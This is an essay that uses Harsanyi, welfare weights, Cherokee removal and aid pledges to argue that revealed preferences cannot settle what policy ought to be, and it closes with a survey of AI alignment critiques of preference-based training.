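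The economist John Harsanyi proposed to exclude two kinds of preference when judging what is good for society. He excluded preferences that differ from people's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind to choose. He also excluded preferences based on malice, such as sadism, envy and resentment. On this view, if a majority would enjoy seeing a minority suffer, that enjoyment does not count in favour of the suffering, however much the majority would pay for it.

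Critics reply that someone has to decide which preferences are malicious, and people who dislike a policy tend to attribute it to malice. The negative weights that the Dutch parties' plans put on the highest earners, for example, could reflect resentment or a mistake about the effects of taxes. Harsanyi also had to make a moral judgement that cruel preferences don't count before he could add up the rest. That is probably the right order, but it means that preferences alone can't settle what ought to be done.

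### Judging a policy by its own weights

The inverse-optimum method, which finds the welfare weights that would make a policy optimal, creates a further problem if officials use those weights to decide whether the policy is good. Suppose that an extra million dollars spent on clinics gives poor people 3 million in benefits, and an extra million spent on roads gives people on middle incomes 6 million. If the government has divided its money optimally, the last million must be worth the same in either use:

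3 × weight on the poor = 6 × weight on the middle.

The weight on the poor is therefore twice the weight on people with middle incomes. If the government moved a million from roads to clinics, then with weights of 2 and 1, poor people would gain 3 × 2 = 6 million and people with middle incomes would lose 6 × 1 = 6 million, so the net value would be zero. If the roads had produced 60 million in benefits instead of 6 million, the weight on the poor would have been 20, and the net value would still have been zero. Every division of the money passes this test, because the weights are calculated by assuming that the division was right.

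In 1968, Burton Weisbrod proposed inferring weights for different groups from the public projects that governments had already chosen. Circularity then became a standard objection. If the earlier choices were right, officials hardly need the weights to correct them, and if the choices were wrong, using the weights repeats the same mistakes in new projects. Other economists, notably Arnold Harberger, thought analysts should count a dollar equally whoever received it. This avoids the circularity but still means choosing a weight of 1 for everyone.

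The World Bank used distributional weights for a time and British Treasury guidance of 2003 recommended them, but American government analysts have rarely if ever used them, according to *Cost benefit analysis and distributional weights*. The OECD's *Distribution and cost-benefit analysis* finds no easy answer to what the weights should be.

Weights from one policy can still help in judging another. Suppose the same government also funds housing, and its last million there could provide either 1 million in benefits to poor tenants or 5 million to middle-income tenants. If the government also considers its division of housing money between the two groups optimal, that division implies a weight of 5 on benefits to the poor, whereas the division between clinics and roads implied 2. Suppose the government then moves 2 million of housing money from poor tenants to middle-income ones, and 1 million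 from roads to clinics.

| | Poor people | People on middle incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving 2 million within housing | −2 million | +10 million |
| Moving 1 million from roads to clinics | +3 million | −6 million |
| **Total** | **+1 million** | **+4 million** |

Both groups gain, so the original budget was wasteful whatever the right weights are. Hendren reasons similarly when he uses the American tax system as an exchange rate between rich and poor. Comparing the policies reveals waste, but it cannot show what weight the poor should have. If both policies had implied a weight of 0.1, the budget would have been consistent but might still have been unjust.

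### A budget for removing the Cherokee

In 1830 the US Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which provided 500,000 dollars for moving Native American nations west of the Mississippi. In 1838 soldiers forced the Cherokee out of their homes in the south-east, and thousands died in camps or on the journey. An economist could infer from the policy that the government gave the interests of the Cherokee very little weight. This would probably be an accurate description of what the government wanted, but if revealed priorities also determine what ought to be done, then removing the Cherokee was right.

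A defender of deference might reply that the Act did not reveal the preferences of the whole society, because women, enslaved people and nearly all Native Americans had no vote. That is true, but the reply depends on a view about who ought to have had a say, which the budget does not supply. The House of Representatives passed the Act by 102 votes to 97. If three members had switched their votes, it would have failed, and the economist would have inferred different weights. It is hard to believe that those three votes determined whether it was wrong to drive people from their homes.

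The government's words were not a reliable guide either. President Andrew Jackson told Congress in December 1830 that Indian removal was a "benevolent policy". Anyone who trusted official statements over spending would have concluded that the government cared about the people it was removing. But in the 1791 Treaty of Holston, the United States had also guaranteed the Cherokee the lands they had not given up, and that statement deserved to be taken seriously.

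### What a pledge adds

The treaty mattered because it was a promise, whatever it showed about American officials' wishes in 1791. A promise can create a duty even when it is made insincerely. A borrower who never intended to repay a loan still owes the money. Evidence that a pledge was only for show therefore reveals something about the pledger's values, but does not show that the pledger is free to ignore it.

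What a government owes depends on what it promised and to whom. Donors who accepted the 0.7 per cent target in 1970 promised their best efforts, so a donor that missed the target broke its word only if it had not tried hard to meet it. The European governments that set themselves a deadline in 2005 took on a heavier duty. The United States refused the target, so it has no promise to keep. It may still have a duty to help people in extreme poverty, as a passer-by may have a duty to rescue a stranger without having promised to.

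A new government has a weak case for dropping a pledge just because its predecessor made it. Governments routinely repay their predecessors' debts and keep their treaties, and lenders and allies would not trust them if they did not. Britain's Parliament can repeal laws passed by earlier parliaments, but that legal power does not settle whether breaking a promise to people abroad is wrong. An emergency can outweigh a promise, so a government that misses its target in a pandemic may have done nothing wrong, though it still owes the other side an explanation and a serious attempt to catch up.

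A mistake about the facts can also weaken a pledge. If donors and recipients both understood the aid target as a way to fill a shortage of capital, and the shortage disappeared, donors might reasonably ask to renegotiate the target, but they could not decide on their own that the promise had lapsed. A promise to do something seriously wrong creates no duty to do it, so a candidate who had promised voters in Georgia that he would drive out the Cherokee would not have been obliged to keep his word.

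Survey answers, informed or not, do not create such duties, because respondents are not making promises. The typical American who said aid should take 10 per cent of the budget did not commit the country to spending that much.

Even insincere statements can do some good. Elster wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", meaning that people who have to justify themselves in public are pushed towards positions they can defend to others. Once a minister has said that development is as important as ever, opponents can quote her when she cuts aid. This gives them some leverage, though the record on aid suggests that it isn't much.

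### People with no vote in the donor country

Even a perfect measure of a donor's preferences would leave out the preferences of the people receiving aid. Ethiopians cannot vote in American elections, and no American politician loses office by disappointing them. The weight that American aid implicitly places on an Ethiopian's welfare therefore reflects only how much Americans value it.

One might reply that American taxpayers are entitled to decide how much of their own money to give. Most people accept that a government may do more for its own citizens than for foreigners, just as parents may do more for their own children. But this permission has limits: parents may pay for their own child's piano lessons before helping with a neighbour's, but they may not take the neighbour's piano. Similarly, a government's preferences should carry less weight in decisions about tariffs, wars and pollution,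 which can harm people abroad, than in decisions about how much to give.

Giving everyone affected a vote would not be a simple solution, because most of the world's people live outside the donor countries and might vote for something like the heavy world tax in Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki's model. But recipients do not need a majority to hold donors to their promises, have a say in how aid programmes work, or object to policies that harm them.

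Anyone who wants donors to respect revealed preferences should say whose preferences they mean. A donor country may favour food parcels because its farmers sell the food, while families who receive cash spend it on roofs and school fees. Respect for choice would then support giving cash, despite the donor's revealed preference, because the families know more about their needs and the aid affects their lives.

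### Between deferring and overriding

Some economists try to use most of people's choices as a guide while allowing for mistakes. They developed their methods mainly to measure what is good for individuals, so the methods need some adaptation before they can be applied to budgets.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a two-step method, which Thoma explains with cafeteria examples. An economist first discards choices that were clearly mistakes. Suppose a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids mince pie because she doesn't know it contains no meat. We then can't learn what is good for her from her choices of worse sweets over the pie. Under a test Bernheim proposed later, a choice is a mistake if the chooser misunderstood the options despite having the information to understand them, and would have chosen something else if she had understood.

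The second step compares the remaining choices. One option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when the first is available. A customer who never takes liquorice, wherever it stands on the counter, is better off with other snacks. If she takes whichever of chocolate or a banana is at eye level, the method leaves the two unranked.

In 2008, John Beshears and colleagues identified kinds of choices that are likely to misrepresent what people want, including those that are passive (such as accepting a default), complicated, unfamiliar, heavily influenced by marketing or concerned with the distant future. National budgets often have all of these features. Officials begin with last year's figures, few legislators understand most of the items, lobbyists press for the items they favor, and many of the benefits arrive years later. By these standards, a budget is often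 weaker evidence of what a government would want on reflection than everyday groceries are of what a shopper wants.

Thoma places Beshears and colleagues among the economists who try to reconstruct the consistent preferences behind inconsistent choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise this approach for treating a person as a rational agent trapped inside a flawed psychology. They doubt that any such agent exists. In Thoma's version of the objection, if the hidden preferences are real, people who choose inconsistently must usually be acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If the preferences are hypothetical, they may have little to do with what those people care about now.

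Robert Sugden's alternative is to judge policies by the options they give people instead of ranking outcomes. In his view, a person is better off if she keeps all her existing options and gains more. This respects her without requiring a theory of what she really wants. He addresses his advice to citizens rather than to a wise planner. But his criterion leaves many decisions open, because most policies add some options and remove others. An increase in aid gives Ethiopians more options and American taxpayers fewer, so the criterion cannot rank it against the existing budget.

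Thoma thinks that Bernheim and Rangel's method survives Sugden's criticism if economists base welfare on people's underlying desires. For example, a customer wants food that is cheap, tasty and healthy, and she forms a preference between snacks only when she has to choose. Economists can correct her when she misunderstands a snack, because they are helping her get what she already wants. But her desires may be too vague to settle whether a cheap, unhealthy snack is better than an expensive, healthy one, in which case there may be no right answer to find, even with a more careful method.

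Harsanyi goes further and defines people's true preferences as what they would want if they were fully informed and reasoned perfectly. Thoma objects that if she knew everything that is publicly known, she might have no desire to read, but this would hardly show that reading is bad for her now. A better version starts from what people currently care about and corrects only their mistakes about how to get it. That requires judging which of their attitudes are aims and which are mistakes, and people disagree about this.

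To see how the approaches differ, suppose an American votes on aid in several referendums. In one, she votes to cut aid because she wrongly believes it takes a quarter of the budget. In two others, she knows the facts but approves a programme listed as "child vaccines" and rejects the same programme listed as "foreign aid".

| Approach | The vote based on a false belief | The votes that depend on wording |
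|---|---|---|
| Ordinary revealed preference | Counts like any other vote | Shows that she is inconsistent |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Does not count, if the true figure was available and would have changed it | Leave the options unranked |
| Reconstructed preferences | Needs correcting | One of them reflects her real preference |
| Sugden's opportunity criterion | Matters only through the options that result | Matter only through the options that result |
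| Idealised preferences | Gives way to how she would vote if informed | Give way to her considered view, if she would reach one |

Bernheim and Rangel's answer goes least beyond the evidence, but their method still needs outside information. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that no analysis of welfare can rest on choices alone, because economists need further assumptions to distinguish what someone wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about inferring rewards from behaviour.

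All these approaches also leave a gap when applied to aid. Most of them equate welfare with a person's well-being, as Bernheim (2008) observes in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*. They might show that a voter would be happier with her choice if she understood the budget. But a vote on aid also affects the child who gets the vaccine, and a method that measures only the voter's interests leaves the child out.

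### What writers on AI conclude

These arguments now matter to AI developers, who train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued that revealed preferences are a poor target for AI systems because people sometimes want things that harm themselves or others. He also doubted that developers could simply find the correct moral theory and program it in. He proposed looking for fair principles that people with different moral views could accept on reflection.

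Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed the criticism in 2024, calling the dominant view "preferentist". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) summarises that view as three assumptions: preferences represent human values adequately, rationality means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and training AI on preference data is a sound way to make it safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this view. They want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social role, such as those of a good assistant, and they want everyone with a stake to negotiate those standards. The 2026 paper adds that present training methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

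*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also favours agreement. It proposes that people with different values deliberate through a fair process and settle on principles they can all endorse, so that no group simply imposes its view. Negotiation among everyone affected would take far too long for most decisions, so an AI system would use quicker methods that approximate the result. Preferences still matter, because the paper assumes that the parties aim for mutual benefit, which it defines by their preferences or welfare. But requiring agreement protects people who would lose if preferences were simply added up, because they can refuse.

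*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, agrees that matching preferences is the wrong aim but considers negotiation risky too. People can have coherent, locally legitimate preferences that still damage society, and a fair procedure among people with bad values may endorse those values. The paper therefore proposes a non-negotiable, objective minimum standard that comes before any agreement. It accepts that this would rule out a vast array of people's actual preferences.

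The removal of the Cherokee helps show what is at stake between the two proposals. Negotiation among the white voters of 1830 could well have endorsed removal, as *Position* would predict, but it almost certainly would not have if the Cherokee had taken part with the power to refuse. The objection is therefore strongest against agreements that leave out some of the people they affect. It still has some force when everyone takes part, because people who have learned to expect very little may agree to a bad bargain. A minimum standard would protect them, but somebody has to write it, and the government that would have written it in 1830 considered removal benevolent.
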